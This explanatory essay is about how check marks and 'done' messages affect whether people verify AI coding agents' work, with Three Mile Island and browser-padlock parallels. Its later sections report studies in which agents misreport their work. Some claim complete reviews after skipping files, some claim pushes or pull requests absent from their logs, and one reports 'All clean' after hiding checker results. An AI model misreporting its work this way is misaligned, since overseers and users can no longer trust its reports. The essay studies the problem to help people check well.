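# How check marks, "done" messages and other completion cues affect whether people verify an AI agent's work

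## What a completion cue tells a user, and when checking is worth the effort

A completion cue is anything an interface shows that suggests a task is finished or correct, such as a check mark, a "done" message or a green test result. Control rooms and web browsers had such cues long before AI did, but they matter more now that people give whole tasks to AI agents and do something else while the agents work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work through many steps.

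Suppose a developer learns that customers cannot log in if they type their email address with a capital letter. The developer describes the bug to an agent and goes to a meeting. Afterwards, the screen shows four ticked items (find the cause, change the login code, add a test, run the tests) and the message "Fixed. All tests pass." The developer can merge the change into the shared code at once, or first spend a few minutes checking whether the bug is gone.

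The agent in this example is a coding agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says coding agents write, test and debug code, running commands much as a human developer does. A computer-use agent works through the screen, using screenshots, clicks, typing and scrolling, so it can operate almost any program that a person can. Its user faces the same choice about whether to check the work. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic uses "outcome" to mean whether the booking database actually holds a reservation.

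The developer has more to go on than the final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish the message from the log of what the agent did. The message is the completion report, in which the agent describes its work and the result. The action log is the list of tool calls (files opened, files edited, commands run), and the software around the model records it as the calls happen, so the model does not compose it. Most users see neither the raw log nor the report alone but a trace, a readable display of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, list what a trace for a computer-use agent typically holds: the plan, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, and screenshots. Some of that is record and some is the agent's own commentary. (Engineers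 also use "trace" for the complete record of a run.)

Some statements in a report are easier to check against the log than others. "I edited the login file" is an action claim, and one line in the log confirms it. "All tests pass" is an outcome claim, and the log supports it only if it records an action that could have shown the claim to be true. Sometimes there is no such action. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined by hand, the report included the sentence "All tests pass," but the only commands in the log were text searches through the test files, so no test had run. Reports are wrong often enough that the developer cannot rely on "Fixed" alone.

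### Who produces the mark

The four ticks probably come from the model, as does the sentence "Fixed. All tests pass." Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a to-do list whose items the model itself moves from pending to in progress to completed. An earlier version of the page gave developers sample code that displays the list and draws a green check mark whenever the model has set an item's status to "completed". The code does not check the work first. Newer Claude models do not keep a written list by default, so such ticks may become rarer, although an application can turn the list back on.

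Other marks come from the software around the model. When a Claude Code session ends, that software sends a result message, with an error label if the agent ran out of its allowed number of turns. A "finished" badge based on this message would mean only that the session ended without such an error, and the login page might or might not work. Exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they stop, are more informative. Zero conventionally means no error, so a zero from a test program is real evidence that the tests it ran passed. But the agent chose which tests to run and may have written some of them. A new test that tries only lower-case addresses will pass whether or not the bug is fixed.

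The most reliable cue comes from an independent check, a test run that another system starts. GitHub's *Status checks*, a help page from the site where many developers store and review code, explains that such marks usually come from external systems that build the software, test it or scan it for flaws. The result doesn't depend on the agent's description of its work. But the page also describes several ways a mark can look better than the code. A skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the project requires that job. Anyone with permission to write to the project can set the state of any check. A check marked "completed" has ended, but it may have failed, timed out or been cancelled.

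A developer may see the same green mark when the model has checked off an item on a list, when a process has ended normally, when tests have passed, or when nobody has run the tests.

### Trust that matches the system

Research on automation offers a standard for how much the developer should believe. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences whether people rely on a machine, but so do workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.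 Too little leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Besides being calibrated on average, trust needs what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Trust has resolution when it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments. A developer who trusts the agent equally to rename a variable and to change login code has trust that lacks both. Showing the same check mark after both jobs doesn't help the developer tell them apart.

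According to Lee and See, people base this trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it, such as whether the agent's last twenty fixes kept working. Process is how the system works, which here could include whether the agent reproduced the login failure before changing any code. Purpose is what its designers built it for. The message "All tests pass" gives evidence of performance in a single case and almost none about process.

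Most of this information reaches people through a display, and surface features can sway them. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organization. Their first design recommendation is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. The theory assumed that a designer had made the display, but an agent writes the account of its own work, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out.

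### When a check pays

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing, so a developer who skips a check is not necessarily careless. Lee and See mention this possibility for operators who monitor machines: what looks like complacency may be a sensible balance between the cost of looking and the probability of a failure. A simple rule expresses the balance. Check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of the check.

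In an illustrative version of the login bug, one such fix in ten is wrong (p = 0.10), trying the login by hand catches half of the wrong ones (d = 0.5), a missed error adds 120 minutes of later work (L = 120), and the check takes 4 minutes (c = 4). Checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 minutes of later work, which is more than the 4 minutes it takes, so the developer should check.

If the ticks and the confident message lower the developer's estimate of p to 0.05, the product falls to 3 and the developer skips the check. The real p is still 0.10, so each skipped check loses 2 minutes on average. The break-even point with these figures is a p of about 0.067, so a cue can stop the developer from checking by lowering their estimate below that, even if they still think the work might contain errors. Whether green marks do this has to be tested, and researchers have tried them on a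 computer-use agent's results. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often an agent should stop for confirmation, makes a similar argument that advertising an agent with optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to overtrust it and to check less, or not at all.

A designer can also reduce c, the time a check takes. If better evidence halves it to 2 minutes, checking is worthwhile again even for the developer who believes that p is 0.05, because the expected saving is 3 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a coding agent whose final message cites the terminal logs and test outputs behind it, so the user doesn't have to search for them. The announcement still calls it essential for users to review all the code themselves. A quick check doesn't help if d is close to zero, as when a user spends two seconds rereading "All tests pass", which finds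 nothing.

Checking less when a cue appears can be reasonable, depending on how often the cue appears on wrong results. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 of 100 fixes are wrong, and that 6 of those 10 fail an independent test run while all the good ones pass. The 94 fixes that pass get a green mark, and 4 of them are wrong. The real p is then about 0.043 and the product is about 2.6 minutes, which is less than the 4 minutes the check takes, so the developer is right to skip it. If the model puts a tick on all 100 fixes, the tick carries no information and p stays at 0.10.

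Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, give the rule a formal basis. In their model a worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort s to put into verifying the result. The worker gains from verification when this quantity, the verification surplus, is positive:

(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a is the chance that the AI's result is right, so 1 − p_a is the p of the simple rule. The chance that effort s finds an error, φ(s), is d, and the cost of that effort, C_v(s), is c. The square bracket is L = p_w(b + ℓ) − C_w, where b is the benefit of success, ℓ is the loss from failure, p_w is the chance that the worker's own second attempt succeeds, and C_w is the cost of making that attempt. L is smaller than the full damage an error would do because the worker still has to fix a mistake after finding it.

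The model also covers mistaken beliefs. Huang and colleagues modeled workers who acted as though the AI were right 70% of the time when the true figure was 65%. That five-percentage-point overestimate was enough to widen the range of workers whose use of AI lowered the quality of their output. This result was calculated from chosen parameters, not observed in people.

The loss L also depends on who bears it. In the paper's default figures, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, so a worker can reasonably skip a check that the employer would want. If the customer support desk absorbs most of the 120 minutes and the developer only 20, checking saves the developer an expected 0.10 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 minute, well under the 4 minutes it takes.

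The simple rule and the model both leave out false alarms, where a check makes a developer doubt a correct fix. If that happens to 5% of the correct fixes and wastes 40 minutes each time, it adds 0.90 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8 minutes to the average time a check takes. The login check is then barely worth doing, because it saves 6 minutes on average and takes 5.8.

### Telling good checking from more checking

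An experiment on completion cues has to measure both the share of wrong results that people accept, which is overreliance, and the share of right results that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured such behavior and explains why easier measures fall short. A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, and people sometimes rely on systems they distrust. The rate at which people agree with the AI does not separate agreement with right answers from agreement with wrong ones. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which limits what they can show about professional developers. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers measure only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. That comparison is useful, but it can hide which kind of mistake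 a design has reduced.

The count should include time, because time is part of c, the effort of checking. It should also include users' confidence, which can rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did with one interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. A user who accepts a wrong result and feels sure of it has little reason to check it again.

The remaining measure compares how often people check wrong results with how often they check right ones. As another illustration, suppose that 100 finished tasks include 20 risky ones, of which 8 are wrong, and 80 routine ones, of which 2 are wrong. The values of d, L and c are the same as before.

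| What the user checks | Checks | Time spent | Errors found, on average | Later work avoided | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 20 risky tasks | 20 | 80 min | 4 | 480 min | 400 min |
| All tasks | 100 | 400 min | 5 | 600 min | 200 min |
| 40 of the routine tasks | 40 | 160 min | 0.5 | 60 min | −100 min |

A design that moved users from the first row to the third would double the checking rate and leave them worse off, so a higher overall rate is not a success by itself. Users cannot see in advance which results are wrong, so they can focus their checking only if the task or the interface gives them some sign of risk. Stakes matter as well as error rates, so a payment may deserve a check even when it is very probably right.

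Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, distinguishes sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well someone tells wrong work from right work, and response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject work regardless of its quality. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything changes their bias but may not change their sensitivity. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people who take advice from AI and finds that a readiness to accept the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

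*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a count of caught errors can be misleading. The reviewers in the study were five language models, not people, so the result is more a warning about measurement than evidence about users. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The researchers varied how detailed an account of the assistant's checking came with each recommendation, and whether each customer review offered as evidence was labeled with the name of the restaurant it was about. The evidence against every wrong recommendation was always in view. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labeling the evidence sharply reduced these false rejections but did not eliminate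 them.

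## Two older status indicators: the valve light at Three Mile Island and the browser padlock

People misread simpler cues long before they had coding agents. In two well-documented cases, operators at Three Mile Island took a control-room light as proof that a valve had closed, and web users took a padlock beside an address as proof that a site was honest. These similar mistakes had different causes and needed different fixes.

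### The valve light

Just after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pumps stopped feeding water to a reactor's steam generators. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened as designed to let some out. Within seconds the reactor shut itself down and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

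A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. Cutting the power was the command to close, so the light showed only that the command had been sent, but the operators assumed that the valve had shut. That assumption is correct unless the valve fails, which is when an operator most needs to know its position.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost more than 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of what it held.

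The operators had other evidence, but they interpreted it assuming the valve was closed. Two minutes in, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank beneath the relief valve, was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely. One of them, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the official inquiry that he had thought the pumps were adding too much water. The system was actually losing water, and steam bubbles forming in the reactor soon pushed the pressurizer level even higher.

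The pipe that drained the valve was also hot. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the heat to the valve's brief opening at the start. He was also used to high readings, because one of the valves on that pipe normally leaked a little. At 4:11 an alarm signaled water collecting in the bottom of the reactor building. About 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, though, and the operators did not connect this one with the valve.

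At about 6 a.m., an engineer from the reactor's supplier asked by telephone whether anyone had shut the block valve, a backup on the same line. The operators shut it at 6:22. Frederick gave two accounts, so it is unclear whether the engineer's question prompted them. In one account, the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. The top of the fuel was already above the water, and nearly another hour passed before the emergency pumps ran at full flow again.

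The light was only part of the cause. The inquiry concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, and it faulted their training. But closing the block valve would also have prevented a serious accident, and for more than two hours the crew saw no reason to close it.

The crew made a similar but smaller mistake that morning. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the backup pumps for the steam generators were running. He missed two lights that correctly showed that the valves between those pumps and the generators were closed, so no water was reaching the generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The crew took eight minutes to find the problem, although the delay made no significant difference to the outcome.

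After the accident, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, required control rooms to have either a direct indication of the relief valves' position or a reliable indication of flow through them. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, set out to evaluate detecting flow with microphone-like sensors on the outside of the valve or the adjoining pipe. Escaping steam is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut valve, so a light driven by such a sensor depends on what the valve is doing, regardless of the command sent to the valve.

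### A counter with the same fault

Software can easily repeat the mistake, because a program can report what it attempted without a separate check of what happened. The developer Roland Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, describes a feature of his website that notifies search engines when a page changes. The feature ran and displayed the number of pages submitted, but it was counting attempts, and the receiving service was rejecting every one.

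In the same week, Leth found that a control for clearing stored copies of pages showed a success message even for page names that matched nothing on the site. The message confirmed only that the control had issued the instruction. When he reread his notes for the quarter, he counted three features that had shipped with success messages that were not based on anything the software had verified.

This is one developer's recollection, and it includes no count of the features whose messages were right, so we cannot tell from it how common the fault is. The fault lasts because people notice a crash, but a job that submits nothing and displays a healthy number looks the same as one that works. Leth discovered the rejected pages only because he was looking for something else.

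### What the padlock certified

Unlike the valve light, the browser padlock was accurate about the connection. It appeared when a page arrived over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, and meant that nobody on the network between the user and the site could read or alter what they exchanged. But the site itself could still be malicious, as *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) points out. A phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal passwords, can receive a password over a private connection.

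People once had some reason to read the padlock as a sign of an honest site. Felt and colleagues explain that the certificate a site needs for HTTPS used to be too hard for a typical phishing site to get. Certificates later became easy to get, and slides from the 2022 SecWeb workshop cite an industry estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks used them in early 2021. The padlock's meaning had not changed, but it no longer helped people tell good sites from bad ones, much as a tick that a model puts on every fix doesn't show which fixes work.

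### Whether people looked at it

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known test of the padlock's effect on behavior. The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank from around Harvard University and asked them to do small online banking tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them read an extra paragraph about the doctor's concern for his password. Software on the laptop made the bank's login page look less secure with each of the last three tasks.

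| What the researchers changed | Entered the password anyway, all participants | Entered it anyway, own accounts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the padlock and "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Also removed the personal image that the bank tells customers to look for | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Replaced the login page with a full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

(The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose responses they could not confirm.)

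No participants stopped when the padlock disappeared, and none mentioned its absence when asked about difficulties with the task. Three of them brought up HTTPS indicators later, while explaining their reactions to a different clue, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why the missing padlock stopped no one. The full-page warning stopped most of the participants who were using their own accounts. But all participants saw the clues in the same order, so the earlier clues may have added to their caution, and Schechter and colleagues say the clues can't be ranked against each other with this design. They also note that this bank's customers may have ignored the padlock because the bank had taught them to look for the image instead.

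Like the padlock, the image could appear when it wasn't safe to log in. Banks told customers that they could safely type their password if they saw the image, but an attacker positioned between the customer and the bank could capture and display it. One participant said he ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the right image.

Participants who used their own accounts behaved more cautiously than the role players. In any experiment on checking, including those on AI agents, people may therefore check made-up tasks with nothing at stake less than they would check their own.

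### What people thought it meant

Felt and colleagues, most of them at Google, surveyed volunteers through an extension for Google's Chrome browser. When volunteers visited a suitable site, they were asked what the symbol beside the address meant. Of the 733 people asked about the green padlock, 40.1% mentioned the connection and 35.7% gave a general answer about security. Only about 3% wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy.

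The 596 people who saw the plain white symbol for an unencrypted page did much worse. About a fifth wrote that the page or connection was not secure, and others mistook the symbol for the site's logo or described the menu that opened when they clicked it. A few thought it meant the page was secure. The sample was 90% male and came largely from technology news sites, so the general public probably understood both symbols less well.

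A later Google study, *It builds trust with the customers* (Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), found far more confusion. It surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States and asked them to choose the padlock's meanings from a list. Only 11% picked connection security alone. Another 59% picked it along with other meanings, such as that it was safe to enter data on the site, and 30% did not pick connection security.

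The gap between 3% and 89% comes partly from the questions. A person who types "secure connection" into an empty box may also believe that the shop is honest but not think to add it, while people tend to tick more when they are given a list of options. "The website is secure" is also vague, so some of the 74% who chose it may have meant the connection. The 11% therefore includes only people with exactly the right idea, and not all of the other 89% were wrong in a way that would cost them money.

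Still, the padlock affected what people said they would do. Each person in the same survey saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop, identical except that it had a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% with the settings icon and 50% with no icon. Only about a quarter of the people who saw no padlock mentioned that it was missing, but few of those people said they would continue.

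Nobody in the bank study reacted to a missing padlock, but a sizeable minority in the survey did. This is most likely because the survey asked people to judge whether the shop was trustworthy, while the bank customers were trying to look up a date. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also suspect that people think about the icon less in ordinary browsing than in a survey.

After all participants had seen the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, 78% of those who had noticed the missing padlock said they would probably continue, up from around 20%. The panel showed that the connection was secure, which is all the padlock had meant, but it contained no evidence that the shop would deliver the goods.

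### Why Chrome replaced it

Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would drop the padlock, in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon*. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the Chrome team's reasons. The team had redesigned the icon in 2016 because users misunderstood it, but five years later only 11% understood its precise meaning. Nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. The FBI and other organizations were publishing guidance that the icon did not mean a site was safe.

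The replacement was a "tune" icon, a symbol associated with settings. Chrome Unboxed reports that the team chose it partly because it does not imply "trustworthy" and is more obviously clickable. It was due on desktop computers with Chrome 117 in early September 2023. Ordinary encrypted pages would no longer get a security badge, but TechSpot notes that Chrome would still warn users about connections that are not secure.

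Google's own survey supports this only in part. When asked where they would click to learn more about the shop, 50% of people chose the padlock and 40% chose the tune icon. The tune icon did slightly better only among people who had not mentioned the padlock. The fall in willingness to order was also a drawback, because the mock-up represented a legitimate shop and anyone who abandoned an order was wrongly rejecting it. The survey included no fraudulent shop, so it cannot show whether people get better at spotting fraudulent shops without a padlock.

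### Two faults and one limit

The valve light was meant to show whether the valve had closed, but it tracked only the instruction to close it. Leth's counter had the same fault, because it was meant to show whether the pages had gone in but counted attempts. Even a careful operator could not have learned the valve's position from the light, so the remedy was a different sensor. The padlock tracked the right thing, but people read too much into it. Changing what it tracked would not have fixed that, so Google changed the symbol.

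Leth gives another example of this kind of overreading. A new safety check in his food journal made one operation 22 times slower, but the tests still passed because nearly all of them checked whether results were correct, not how long they took. He learned of the slowdown only because one test happened to have a time limit.

The comparison with AI agents is limited because designers had fixed what the light and the padlock responded to, so each meant the same thing every time it appeared. Engineers could trace the light's wiring, and regulators could order a better indicator for every plant. Google could survey 1,880 people about one icon and then replace it for everyone. People can at least learn how much to trust a cue like that, because its meaning doesn't change.

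An agent writes a new completion report for each task, and the same sentence can appear whether or not the agent ran a test. Leth calls such a report "a plausible account of what probably happened, assembled afterwards". Redesigning the check mark beside it does not change how the agent writes it.

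## Coding agents' completion reports compared with what the agents did

Leth wrote that the agents in his own projects assemble their reports afterwards. In 2026 several research groups tested the same suspicion by comparing completion reports with action logs, using both tasks they had built and recordings of real work.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They looked for overclaims, completion reports in which an agent claims work that its own record shows it did not do. Identifying an overclaim does not require judging whether the agent meant to mislead, and an agent can overclaim even when the work it delivers is good.

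The OverclaimBench test has five tasks. In each, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. Three folders contain code, and the agent has to audit a billing service's security, review the settings of a cloud infrastructure, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. Another folder contains mathematical proofs to check, and the last contains a software team's backlog to turn into a work plan. The smallest folders hold 100 files and the largest more than 500, but every model can handle the full text of any one folder at once.

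The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were commercial models from the Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini families, run in their makers' own command-line programs. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were run in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The test of whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. Software checked the log and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. A language model then compared the agent's report and brief with the list of touched files and sorted the runs that had missed a file into three groups. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, so an agent that didn't mention a gap had failed to answer part of the request.

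| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either did not mention the gap in its report or claimed a complete review. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and mentioned the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 54.

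Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents that falsely claimed a complete review had still found the important problems. They planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a service that stored and returned full payment-card numbers. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them, and 1.8% when they had not.

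Agents missed the most defects in the runs where they admitted a gap, but they at least warned the reader. Many of these runs were on the proof task, where defects were especially hard to find, so the miss rates partly reflect each group's mix of tasks and don't isolate the effect of skipping files.

Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. An agent may also read a file in full without really checking it. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. Some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, didn't flag the change, and approved the proof. They also certified that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and rebuilt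 it from memory.

### How much to believe a report that admits no gap

Users can see only whether the report admits a gap, not which row of the table their run belongs to. The researchers recorded no such admission in 988 of the 1,140 runs, and in 366 of those 988 (37%) the agent had touched every file. The figures in this subsection are calculated from the paper's table.

Before a user of these agents reads the report, the chance that the review skipped a file is 67.9%. If the report discloses no gap, the chance falls only to 63.0%. When the checking rule is applied with a skipped file as the error, such a report should barely change the user's estimate of p, while a report that discloses a gap should change it much more.

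The 37% also combines rates that differ widely between models. Claude Fable 5 had touched every file in 54% of the runs where it did not report a gap. For GPT-5.6-terra the figure was 20%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was zero, in 34 runs.

The percentages apply to long, tedious reviews, where an agent is more likely to skip a file and the user would find it hard to notice. They don't imply a 63% chance of skipped work when a developer asks an agent to fix one login bug. Smyth and colleagues deliberately used large folders with evidence spread over several files, because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

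### Sharing the work among subagents

Many agents can split the work on a large folder among subagents, which return their findings to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times on the same tasks, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
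| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those runs that did not admit the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Runs that touched every file, among those with no admitted gap (calculated) | 48% | 69% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, since agents with subagents were even less likely to admit the gaps that remained. This drop in admissions came from the Claude models, because the GPT models hardly ever admitted a gap with or without subagents. The last row matters more to someone reading a report. Reports with no admitted gaps were more often right when the agent had used subagents, because fewer gaps remained.

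The remaining gaps were harder to detect from the report, because only 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews mentioned a gap. This may be partly because the main agent relies on what its subagents tell it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### What reports of real work leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. They measured how much of each session its report conveyed. Omission is the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to:

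omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

It averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned 9.4% of what the agents had done.

Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The researchers had a language model list the types of action each report implied, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the list with the log. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when most of the listed actions happened and the list includes most of the actions that did. The average score was 0.202.

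Short reports necessarily score poorly on both measures because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report with four accurate claims about 59 actions has an omission of 55/59, or 0.93. If the language model listed four actions correctly, its F1 would be 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few developers want to read about every file an agent opened. Neither measure shows whether a report's claims are true or whether it leaves out something important.

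A sparse report is also a weak warning sign. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed code the agent had written.

The researchers also found false claims by hand. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, the shared online copy of the project. Its log contained file reads, three edits and commands that display the state of the project, but no push. Another agent reported that it had created pull request 117, a proposed change that others can review. Its log contained only commands that inspect an automated test run, followed by reads of some configuration files. Both statements are action claims, so anyone who opened the log could have refuted them.

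### An automated judge that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used software to count false claims across thousands of sessions. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or command against the log, and a language model to classify most of the others as supported by the log or not. They then judged 99 of the claims the model had classified, without seeing its answers.

The model accepted 67% of the claims, and the researchers accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected, so an interface that used the model to place check marks would have put them beside 37 of the 63 claims the researchers found unsupported.

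Because of this failure, the study gives no reliable estimate of how many claims in real reports are false. The automated count was 35.3%, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it and regard it as too low because the judge erred toward leniency. The hand-checked claims can't provide an estimate either, because the researchers chose them to cover each kind of verdict the model gave and left out all the claims that the simple rules had settled. The omission figure is safer, because a lenient judge finds too many matches between claims and actions and so understates omission.

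### Reports that follow an abandoned plan

Many of the agents also stated a plan before or during the work, and on average they abandoned about 28% of the planned steps. To test whether the report then describes the plan or the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. They calculated the share of the report's steps that match the plan in order, and subtracted the share that match the log in order.

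Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests. It then reports that it did all three steps. All three reported steps match the plan and two of the three match the log, so the index is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

The median index over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to what the agent did. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents departed most, their reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than what they had done.

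The definitions guarantee part of this correlation. The index can be positive only when an agent skips or reorders planned steps, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan. The researchers allowed for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this effect. The index also compares only types of action, so a different edit counts the same as the planned one.

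The result is therefore suggestive, and it is especially relevant to ticked lists because an agent often writes the list before it starts. If reports do tend to reflect the plan more than the work, a fully ticked list and a matching final message do little to confirm each other, since both may repeat what the agent intended to do.

### False and unsupported claims in real reports

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 real sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This share excludes false reports that developers didn't notice. It grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message. But the growth was not statistically significant within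 either command-line or editor-based sessions, so some of it may come from a shift toward command-line agents, where such complaints are more common.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined the SWE-chat cases in that group more closely. They kept the cases in which the agent, when challenged, admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported, and sorted 339 such claims into four categories. A few claims fit more than one category.

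| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old version |

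The agents in these cases had actually done much of the work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the pull request the user cared about was linked to a branch in a different repository. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A third reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output to show only that the check had run, not whether it had found errors.

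A green mark for the 225 tests would have been accurate, as the padlock was about the connection, but a user who took it to cover the whole task would have been wrong. The log did contain a successful push, so to find the problem someone had to compare the push's destination with the one the user had asked for.

Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The recorded time excludes the gap between an agent's output and the user's next message, so it leaves out most of the time the user spent reading and testing. These figures cover only errors that a user caught, and the study has none for errors that nobody caught.

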